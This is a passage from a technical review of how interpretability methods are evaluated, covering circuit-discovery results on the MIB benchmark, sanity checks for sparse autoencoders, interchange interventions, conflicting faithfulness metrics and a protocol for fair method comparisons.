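max(‖a_v‖ − ‖a_u − a_v‖, 0)

If the input of v is (3, 1), an earlier unit that wrote (2, 0) scores 4 − 2 = 2. A unit that wrote (−1, 0), opposing the others, scores zero. The score doesn't depend on the task's answer, which probably explains why the method was worse than random in three of the eleven combinations of model and task. It did much better than random on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.22 compared with 0.75.

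Circuits of whole units also did badly. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 on neurons and 0.03 on edges. Mueller and colleagues count a unit as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron as a proportional share of them, so these circuits can't leave out the connections that a task doesn't use. The difference therefore isn't evidence that the neuron scores were inaccurate.

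Counterfactual patching gave better circuits than mean or optimal ablation, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 and 0.30 in the same setting. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses counterfactual patching. As with replacement values for inputs, the method that matches the test usually does best.

RelP gave more accurate estimates for single units in other models, but it did not clearly improve circuits built from edges in Llama-3.1. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that its average CMD over five tasks was 0.08, the same as for attribution patching and slightly better than the 0.10 for integrated gradients over the inputs. RelP had a small advantage in this comparison because they reported the best of several RelP variants.

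### Why exact scores for single edges can mislead

Exact patching measures the effect that the other methods only estimate, yet it did far worse than them on Qwen-2.5 and ranked the known circuit's edges worse than random. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it was so slow. They also note that the effect of patching one edge may not predict the effect of patching many at once, which is a deeper problem.

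Suppose two heads have activations a and b, which are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the output is m = a + b − ab. Either head alone produces the full output of 1, so patching only one changes nothing. Exact patching therefore gives both heads a score of zero and may leave both out of the circuit. Attribution patching also gives zero, since the slope for a is 1 − b = 0, and likewise for b. Integrated gradients averages the slope as both heads move from 0 to 1 together. That average is ½, so each head scores ½ and the scores add up to the output.

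The reverse problem arises if m = ab, where the output needs both heads. If an analyst starts from the counterfactual prompt and restores one head at a time, neither restoration has any effect, so both heads again score zero.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues ran both kinds of exact test on whole attention heads and MLPs. Patching one unit at a time gave an average CPR of about 1.15 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with 1.30 for ten-step integrated gradients. Restoring one unit at a time gave 0.28, close to the random level. Exact single patches are therefore a good check on a gradient's estimates of single-unit effects, but they are not the ground truth for which units belong in a circuit.

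Scoring many edges together doesn't solve the problem by itself. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over all edges at once. In Qwen-2.5, its CMD was 0.03 on IOI but 0.20 on multiple choice, where it did worse than attribution patching.

### Combining methods and dropping unstable edges

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods that three teams submitted to MIB. One team averaged the edge scores from attribution patching and both kinds of integrated gradients. Its best version added a fourth set of scores from edge pruning, which learns a mask by gradient descent. The team used integrated gradients to set the mask's starting values.

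Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. It resampled the training prompts many times and dropped the edges whose average score changed sign from one resample to another. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores, and the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores. It also replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit.

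Arad and colleagues compare the submissions' results on the hidden test set with baseline figures that match those for MIB's public test set. The table below gives CPR on IOI and uses the hidden-set baseline figures from Mueller and colleagues instead.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 2.04 |
| Four methods averaged | 2.43 | 1.88 | not submitted | not submitted |
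| Unstable edges dropped | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |

Averaging still helped on both models, but the filtering method had a clear advantage only on Llama-3.1. Its CMD results mostly matched the best baselines, except on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where its CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.12 for plain attribution patching.

The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of edges. This worked well on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but the CMD was 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best and that the choice depends on the measure. They did not compare running times.

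### Learning the ranking directly

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution had taken first place on the leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next method.

The method learns one score for every edge. Each training step draws a random circuit size k and turns the scores into a mask with values between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Activations on edges with low mask values are then moved most of the way to their counterfactual values. The program measures the logit difference and adjusts the scores to raise it. Because k changes at every step, a single ranking of edges has to work for circuits of all sizes, each of which contains the smaller ones.

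This accounts for how edges work together, but it also trains the scores on almost exactly what CPR measures. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference, averaged over circuit sizes, is several times the full model's. By the inequality above, their average CMD must be at least 4.6, about six times as bad as random. These circuits are good at promoting the right answer, but they don't show how the model normally arrives at it. An analyst who wants to know that could instead train the scores to match the full model's logit difference.

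Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise the problems with CPR and propose a second measure, compactness. This is how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size, which gives small circuits more weight. On the validation prompts, their standard edge method had an average compactness of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for integrated gradients over the inputs. They could raise compactness by drawing small values of k more often, but this lowered CPR somewhat.

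They also retested other methods on whole heads and MLPs, this time with and without RelP's attention rule. The table gives CPR on the validation prompts.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| RelP, attention weights frozen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| RelP, attention weights not frozen | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
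| AttnLRP | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.83 | 1.57 | 2.06 |

RelP did no better than random on IOI in GPT-2 Small when the attention weights were frozen. When they were not frozen, as in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' own tests, RelP did nearly as well as integrated gradients on that model but still failed on Qwen-2.5. AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the attention weights, matched integrated gradients on average and needed only one backward pass per prompt.

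## Testing whether learned features are the ones the model uses

Attention heads, neurons and edges are parts of the model, so an analyst only has to test which of them matter. A learned feature, however, may not correspond to anything the model uses. It helps to ask separately whether a set of features reconstructs the activations, whether the features make sense to people, and whether the model computes with them.

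A dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations exactly without containing the model's true features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are active with strengths 2 and 1, giving the activation vector (2, 1). The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), with the same strengths, also add up to (2, 1), though neither is a true feature. Similarly, a feature can track a concept perfectly even if the model reads the same information from somewhere else.

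### Which test bears on which claim

*SAEBench* (2025) collects the usual tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The table adds two others, feature sensitivity and the causal-variable track of the MIB benchmark. MIB's circuit track appeared in the previous section.

| Test | What it measures | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How much of the activations' variance the features rebuild | Rebuilding |
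| Automated interpretability | How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | Meaning |
| Feature sensitivity | How often a feature is active on new texts like its examples | Meaning |
| Sparse probing | How well a few features predict a labelled concept | Meaning |
| SCR and TPP | How removing features changes a separate classifier | Meaning |
| RAVEL, MIB causal variables | How changing features changes the model's answers | Use by the model |

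In sparse probing, the analyst picks the k features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a linear classifier on them. As with the probes discussed earlier, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses those features. *SAEBench* also includes spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which remove features and measure the effect. But they measure it on a probe the analyst trained, so they don't test what the language model uses either.

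SAEs have not done especially well at probing, which is another test of their usefulness. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAE probes sometimes beat simpler probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler probes did not consistently improve results.

### Descriptions that fit too few or too many texts

Automated interpretability scoring uses two language models. The first writes a short description of a feature based on texts that strongly activate it. The second uses that description to predict which of a new set of texts activate the feature. If half of the new texts do, random guessing scores 0.5.

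A high automated interpretability score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on transformers with random weights can score about as well as those trained on trained transformers. A random network may preserve patterns already present in its input text, which an SAE can then find.

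The score can also miss cases where a feature fails to activate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They didn't use a written description of the feature because a vague one would produce the wrong texts and give a good feature a low score.

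They tested a public SAE with about a million features for the language model Gemma-2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the generated texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the generated texts were suitable, human raters compared some that had failed to activate a feature with real examples of that feature. The raters judged 79 percent of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, close to the 83 percent for generated texts that did activate the feature.

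Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of reduced sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive because a narrower one such as "algebra" is active instead. The averages include only fairly common features that still respond to shortened texts. This restriction excluded 79 percent of the features in the largest SAEs, so the figures may not hold for rare ones.

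Low sensitivity limits what an analyst can conclude from an attribution. If a "harmful request" feature has no score on a prompt, the prompt may still be a harmful request. But texts that look the same to people may differ in a way that affects the model, so low sensitivity doesn't prove that the feature is wrong.

### Interchange interventions

To test the third claim, the analyst first states a hypothesis about the steps in the model's computation. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this in MIB with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the model computes a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise, and then adds the carry to the tens digits.

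For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. An interchange intervention runs the hypothesis on 17 + 25 but replaces its carry with the 0 from 30 + 47, so the tens digit becomes 3 and the answer becomes 32.

The analyst then does the same to the language model by activation patching, copying only the features proposed as the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the model answers 32, the result supports the hypothesis. An answer of 42 would mean that the swapped features had no effect, and 77 would suggest that they held the whole answer to 30 + 47.

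The score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the model and the hypothesis give the same answer after the swap. Mueller and colleagues use only prompts that the model already answers correctly. Half of their addition pairs are random, so the carry differs in about half of those. The other half always require a new answer. For example, giving 17 + 75 the carry from 11 + 71 should change the answer from 92 to 82. A swap that never changed the model's answer would therefore score about 25 percent, which is the baseline for addition scores.

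### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold C + D and C − D, where C is the carry and D is something unrelated. On the first prompt, C = 1 and D = 2, so the activations are (3, −1). On the second, C = 0 and D = 5, so they are (5, −5). Replacing only the first neuron's activation with its value from the second prompt gives (5, −1), which corresponds to C = 2 and D = 3. This changes both variables and sets neither to its value on the second prompt. Replacing the component along the direction (1, 1) instead gives (2, −2), which changes C to 0, its value on the second prompt, and leaves D at 2.

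Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in a model's activations that correspond to the variables in a hypothesis about how the model computes its answers. It starts from random orthogonal directions, performs interchange interventions along them, and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the model's answers match the hypothesis as often as possible. The analyst has to supply the hypothesis and many pairs of prompts, along with the answers the hypothesis predicts.

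This supervision makes DAS a demanding standard for SAEs, which learn features without any information about which variable will be tested. DAS shows how well directions fitted to a variable can isolate it, and Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods. However, DAS can't discover new variables, because researchers must specify the variable in advance.

### Results on MIB's causal variables

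The benchmark's other features also receive some supervision. For single neurons (here, entries of the residual stream), principal components and SAE features, a program uses the same hypothesis to learn which ones to swap. Their directions are already fixed, unlike those in DAS. The last method swaps the whole activation vector.

On ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the hypothesis's two variables are the position of the right answer and the letter that labels it. Suppose the first prompt labels its options A to D, and the second labels them P to S and has the right answer last. Swapping the second prompt's position into the first should make the model answer D, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer S. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted result in Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

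| Method | Answer letter | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 (94) | 76 (88) |
| Selected neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) |
| Selected principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) |
| Selected SAE features | 70 (89) | 54 (70) |
| Whole vector | 63 (100) | 43 (74) |

For the answer letter, the best-layer scores are a poor measure of how good a split is, because swapping the whole vector already scores 100. In some layer the vector presumably holds the final answer and little else that matters, so there is nothing to separate. The layer averages and the position variable are more informative. For position, the best SAE scored lower than the unsplit vector, and the same was true in Llama-3.1, where the SAE scored 67 and the unsplit vector 72.

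SAE features did worse on average than selected neurons for both variables. DAS found directions that did better than the neurons, so the model could still contain all the necessary directions. The shortfall comes from the particular public SAEs that Mueller and colleagues used, at least for these variables.

The gap was smaller on RAVEL, which tests whether a method can change one attribute of a city while preserving its others. For a city's continent, country and language in Gemma-2, SAE features scored 64, 49 and 53; selected neurons scored 66, 53 and 54; and DAS scored 75, 57 and 62.

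No method isolated the carry in addition well. In Gemma-2, every method averaged between 29 and 33, close to the 25 expected if the swap did nothing. In Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 54 and reached 65 at its best layer, compared with averages of 47 for neurons and 38 for SAE features. The models may not compute a carry at all, or may represent it in a way that these methods can't isolate. A low score could therefore mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the features are.

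### Nonlinear features

Arad and colleagues report that one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions for the 2025 shared task, in two versions. The simpler version passed the features through tanh, which maps every number to the range from −1 to 1, and the other added a small neural network. On RAVEL in Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the layer averages from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. The version with the network did about equally well. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53, about the same as ordinary DAS. The team submitted no results for ARC.

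A more flexible method can also succeed for the wrong reason. If an activation holds only the two ones digits, a flexible function could compute a carry from them. The analyst could then swap that carry, and the function could translate the result back into digits that make the model answer 32. The intervention would work even though the model never computed a carry. Arad and colleagues warn about this problem in general and call for further validation.

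The unchanged carry score suggests that the tanh version can't produce just any variable. A stronger control would fit the same features to an invented variable that the model's task doesn't require. If the invented variable scored as well as the real one, the test would show only how flexible the features are.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE scores when part of it can't learn. They compared fully trained SAEs with three controls:

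- In the frozen decoder, every feature's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, a direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each feature responds to stay random, while its threshold and direction are learned.

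The paper's summary compares the fully trained SAE with the best control on each test. On automated interpretability, the best control scored 0.87 and the SAE scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing with one feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL, a test of causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder was the best control for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder was the best for probing.

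The table shows the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B. (BatchTopK keeps the highest feature scores in a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between tokens.)

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, similarity at least 0.8 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, at least 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
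| Soft-frozen, at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to resemble activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The differences look smaller than they are because the baseline for both probing and editing is about 0.5, not zero. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing also scores about 0.5. Above this baseline, the fully trained SAE gains 0.22 on editing, and a frozen decoder gains only 0.05 or 0.06.

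The same calculation weakens the editing results for the other two layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, where the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52. The controls nearly match the trained SAEs, but none of them does much better than an edit with no effect.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so each direction can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of reaching 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is practically zero, but a partial match may be enough for editing. The encoder is unrestricted,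 and it determines the interpretability and probing scores because both depend on when a feature is active.

The paper describes editing and probing as largely stable when the limit is tightened from 0.8 to 0.95. When the comparison also includes the fully frozen decoder, the editing score falls at every step, from 0.728 to 0.562, so the learned part of the directions matters. Probing shows no such trend.

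Trained SAEs usually do better than the controls in the statistical tests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, and the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Saying that the controls match trained SAEs therefore overstates the overall result, but the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an SAE can score respectably on these tests without having learned its directions or its activation patterns. A new SAE should be compared with such controls, each of which takes about 12 hours to train on one data-centre graphics card.

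### Recovering features that are known

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number of active ones. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

In the easier setting, where all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200.

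In the harder setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered 7 to 9 percent. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features.

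But the SAEs captured a larger share of the activity than of the features, because the features they recovered were mostly the common ones. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activations, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. TopK's 43 percent in the harder setting is therefore a much better result than it appears, unless the analyst is looking for something rare.

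TopK also did best on a separate artificial dataset with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the SAE's design, so the failure of three designs doesn't show that SAEs fail in general.

### "The metrics can't tell" and "the features aren't there"

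An early abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version concludes only that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are not passing a verdict on SAEs. Their experiments on real models support the later conclusion, not the earlier one. If a test scores learned and random features similarly, a high score is weak evidence that the learned features are real, but the similarity is no evidence that they are false.

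Korznikov and colleagues don't always keep to this distinction. On real activations, partly frozen TopK SAEs scored about as well as a fully trained one. From this, they infer that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. But if these tests can't detect real features, they would give the same result whether or not TopK had found them.

Two later papers help separate the two possibilities. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds to check the test's reliability. For ordinary sparse probing with one feature, two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap between the trained SAE and its best control is only 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but their trained SAE's score had a standard deviation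 of 0.026 between runs.

A newer version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five and can reliably detect differences as small as 0.004. Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests. Running it on the frozen controls would show whether their near-tie on probing is due to measurement noise.

SCR and TPP had more serious problems. When the 500 most relevant features were removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAE trained, as if training made the SAE worse. On artificial data, SCR scores were negatively correlated with true quality when many features were removed. Chanin advises against using either test.

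Even the better tests are unreliable for comparing SAEs that differ only slightly. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A slightly better score from one run is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

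The other paper, by Ma and colleagues, provides evidence that learned directions do matter in the model's computation. In its removal experiments, described earlier, the effects of removing SAE features were closer to additive than those of removing randomly rotated directions in all 18 combinations of model and task and all 33 comparisons across layers. The rotations kept the same subspace, so the advantage must come from the choice of directions within it.

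Reconstruction quality did not predict this advantage. Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error correlated only weakly (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong.

Features are convenient for explanation when their effects add up, but unlike an interchange intervention, a test of additivity doesn't identify the variable a feature stands for. Ma and colleagues also used rotations as controls instead of partly frozen SAEs. If an SAE with a frozen decoder did as well on their test as a trained one, the advantage would come from how the encoder determines when features are active rather than from the learned directions.

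## Setting up a fair comparison of methods

The choice of baselines, replacement values and metrics can decide a comparison before anyone runs it. DePass, for example, beat averaged attention weights in its own removal test and lost to them in a later one that removed tokens differently. The order below fixes each choice before the results can influence it:

1. State the claim, including the result that would refute it.
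2. Fix the output to explain, the parts to score and the test cases.
3. Choose baselines that rule out simpler reasons for a good score.
4. Choose the intervention and at least one alternative.
5. Tune every method, including the baselines, on separate data.
6. Run the test and report the differences, their uncertainty and the cost of each method.

### Deciding what to measure

"Faithfulness" can refer to more than one test. Suppose a model outputs 3 · max(a, b) + 2c. Each input is 1, so the output is 5, and removing an input sets it to 0. The table compares three attributions by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both for the top-ranked input only, and by infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attribution scores predict and the actual change, here when each input is removed alone.

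| Scores for a, b, c | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 20 | 2 | 3 | 108 |

Ranking c first gives a better comprehensiveness score, because b can compensate when a is removed. Ranking a first gives a better sufficiency score, because a preserves more of the output by itself than c does. Only infidelity detects that the last row exaggerates c tenfold.

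Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The intended use has to justify each choice. Their case study concerns the notices in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. One bank proposed picking the reasons with the highest average contribution under a version of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports some of this procedure's choices and leaves others open.

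The analyst has to recompute every baseline instead of copying published scores. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* uses the same images, resolution, target class, reference and removal steps for every method in a table, because the areas under the insertion and deletion curves depend on all of these.

### Baselines

| Baseline | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random order, or a random split with parts of the same size | Any ranking or split would have scored as well |
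| Unsplit activations | The split adds nothing |
| Plain neurons | The network's own units would have been enough |
| A cheap score, such as gradient times input | The extra computation is unnecessary |
| The new method without its key ingredient | The gain comes from another part of the method |

Exact intervention is a standard to match, not to beat, and only for the effects of single parts.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed a key component from each of several methods for explaining a classifier of breast MRI scans. One method was Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by the gradients of a chosen class. To remove its dependence on the class, they averaged its maps over all classes. Its area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Two methods based on attention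 weights, which never depend on the class, scored 0.407 and 0.413. Grad-CAM's lead over them therefore seems to come from information about the class. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients instead of positive ones, which may have contributed to the rise.

### Circular comparisons

A comparison is circular when a method computes its scores with the same ablation that the metric uses to evaluate them. For example, if a deletion test covers the same patches with the same colour as occlusion, no other method can cause a larger drop in the model's output at the first step.

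*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on four document-processing models, using eight datasets and 17 metrics. Occlusion ranked first for faithfulness, but most of the faithfulness metrics used the same reference values as the attribution methods, which gave occlusion an advantage. That advantage can't explain all the results, because raw attention weights, which need no reference value, also ranked near the top. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), the creators of another benchmark, M4, acknowledged a similar advantage for LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked inputs.

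Training can also make a comparison circular. Shanklin and colleagues say DeepFaith uses ten faithfulness metrics to train an explainer, and *DeepFaith* (2025) reports its results on ten. If they are the same ten, good scores mainly show that the training worked. Average ranks also need careful reading, because they depend on which other methods are in the table. On one image task, DeepFaith had a better average rank than Kernel SHAP (3.4 to 4.2), although Kernel SHAP did better on seven of the ten metrics.

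An analyst can detect a circular result by changing the ablation used in the metric while keeping the one used in the method. If the method's lead disappears, it probably came from the match between the two ablations. Poolpol and colleagues tried four ablations, including one that stops the transformer from attending to the removed patches. The table gives deletion areas.

| Method | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention mask |
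|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored close to random, so that test could hardly distinguish good rankings from bad ones. The same two methods led under all four ablations, though not always in the same order. Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the ablation is therefore too strong for the top two methods.

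### How far metrics agree

Saifullah and colleagues found strong correlations between the rankings from five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and two based on removal curves. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated with those five at roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of them. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail check that the output changes steadily, and a little noise was enough to cause a failure. Infidelity, which they calculated with added noise, gave nearly the same value for most methods.

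The five metrics that agreed also shared reference values and input groups, so their agreement does not amount to five independent confirmations. LATEC, a broader 2024 benchmark, covered 17 methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that conflicts between LATEC's metrics made the rankings unreliable.

Methods can also score nearly the same on a metric and still give different explanations. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes one customer at a time. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input backward through the network. Altering the customer that a method scored highest changed the network's next move about half the time, and the three methods' average rates were within 0.02 of each other. Yet for one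 type of network, the gradient assigned about 60 percent of the credit to demand and vehicle capacity, while integrated gradients assigned over 40 percent to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT assigned the largest share to the planner's running state.

The test altered customers, but the disagreement was about the kinds of information attached to them. Two methods can pick the same customer for different reasons. Altering all the time windows and then all the demands would test the disputed claim directly.

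Sarpong and Commey recommend several checks before reporting that two methods disagree. Both methods should use the same reference and notion of absence, explain the same output at the same level of detail, and have small approximation errors. The routing result may not pass these checks, because a plain gradient measures sensitivity, while the other two methods measure contributions relative to a reference input.

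### Uncertainty and repeated tests

Methods should be compared on each input separately, because some inputs are easy for every method. In Poolpol and colleagues' test with black patches, the confidence intervals for a random order and Gradient Attention Rollout overlap. This overlap doesn't show that the two are equally good, because both were tested on the same scans, and the difference between their scores on each scan may vary much less than the scores do.

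*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses differences within cases. It measures the gap between the attribution's order and a random order on each of 30 sales series, then tests whether the average gap is zero. The paper argues that an effect must be large relative to the variation to be significant with only 30 series. But at the usual 5 percent level, an average gap of 0.37 standard deviations is enough for significance, and a random order is the easiest baseline to beat.

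Testing many pairs of methods produces false findings. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so about four would appear to differ at the 5 percent level even if all the methods were equally good. Saifullah and colleagues first used a Friedman test to check whether any of the methods differed. They then compared pairs using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests with Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Many apparent differences in rank were not significant after the correction.

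Counting equivalent methods as separate tests can mislead. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests on their linear probe survived correction. Three of the four methods are mathematically identical for such a probe, so only two of four distinct tests survived. They split their data into 47,144 sentences for fitting, 10,102 for choosing settings and 10,103 for the final evaluation, which is a good model for step 5.

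Random seeds should be counted separately from test cases. When Afifi retrained the same kind of network with different seeds, the explanations agreed on the most important customer only about half the time. Testing a claim about a type of network therefore requires several copies trained with different seeds.

### Toolkits and checklists

Quantus is a software library with several dozen metrics for faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, response to randomisation and mathematical properties such as completeness. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes one of them, Faithfulness Estimate, which alters inputs and compares the changes in prediction with the attribution scores. Its values range from −1 to 1. Researchers were still using Quantus in 2026, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it.

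OpenXAI, released in 2022, supplies tabular datasets, trained models and metrics for faithfulness, stability and fairness. For logistic regression, it can also compare attributions with the model's known coefficients. Because its datasets are tabular, it doesn't suit comparisons on images or language models.

A shared toolkit doesn't make results comparable if researchers use different settings, so *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) fixes all of Quantus's settings across the networks it compares. Computing time also differs between metrics. For models with many outputs per document, Saifullah and colleagues' library took 10 to 13 milliseconds per output for metrics that remove random inputs and about 2.3 seconds for metrics that remove inputs in ranked order. The random-removal metrics are faster because the same run can be used for every output.

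Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist has ten items:

1. the model and the output explained
2. how inputs are grouped and displayed
3. the reference value
4. the meaning of absence
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the mathematical properties satisfied
7. approximation error and seeds
8. a randomisation check
9. one faithfulness and one stability metric
10. known failure modes

They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers a single attribution well but has no items for baselines or for the data used in tuning. One of their completed examples reports an insertion area of 0.74, which is hard to interpret without the area for a random order.

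*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a similar form for metrics. It includes a field for how a method could score well without being more faithful. In the example for deletion, the concern is that a method might choose pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. The example treats a high deletion score as good, although a smaller area under the deletion curve is usually better, and the form has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better.

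### A completed protocol

Suppose a researcher has a method that splits a 512-channel layer of an image classifier into four subspaces for each class, and claims the method ranks image patches more faithfully than LRP and integrated gradients.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Logit of the class predicted for the intact image |
| Ranking | Each of 196 patches gets the largest of its four subspace scores |
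| Data | 50 classes, each with 500 images for learning subspaces, 10 for tuning and 12 for testing |
| Main baselines | LRP with composite rules; integrated gradients with 50 steps |
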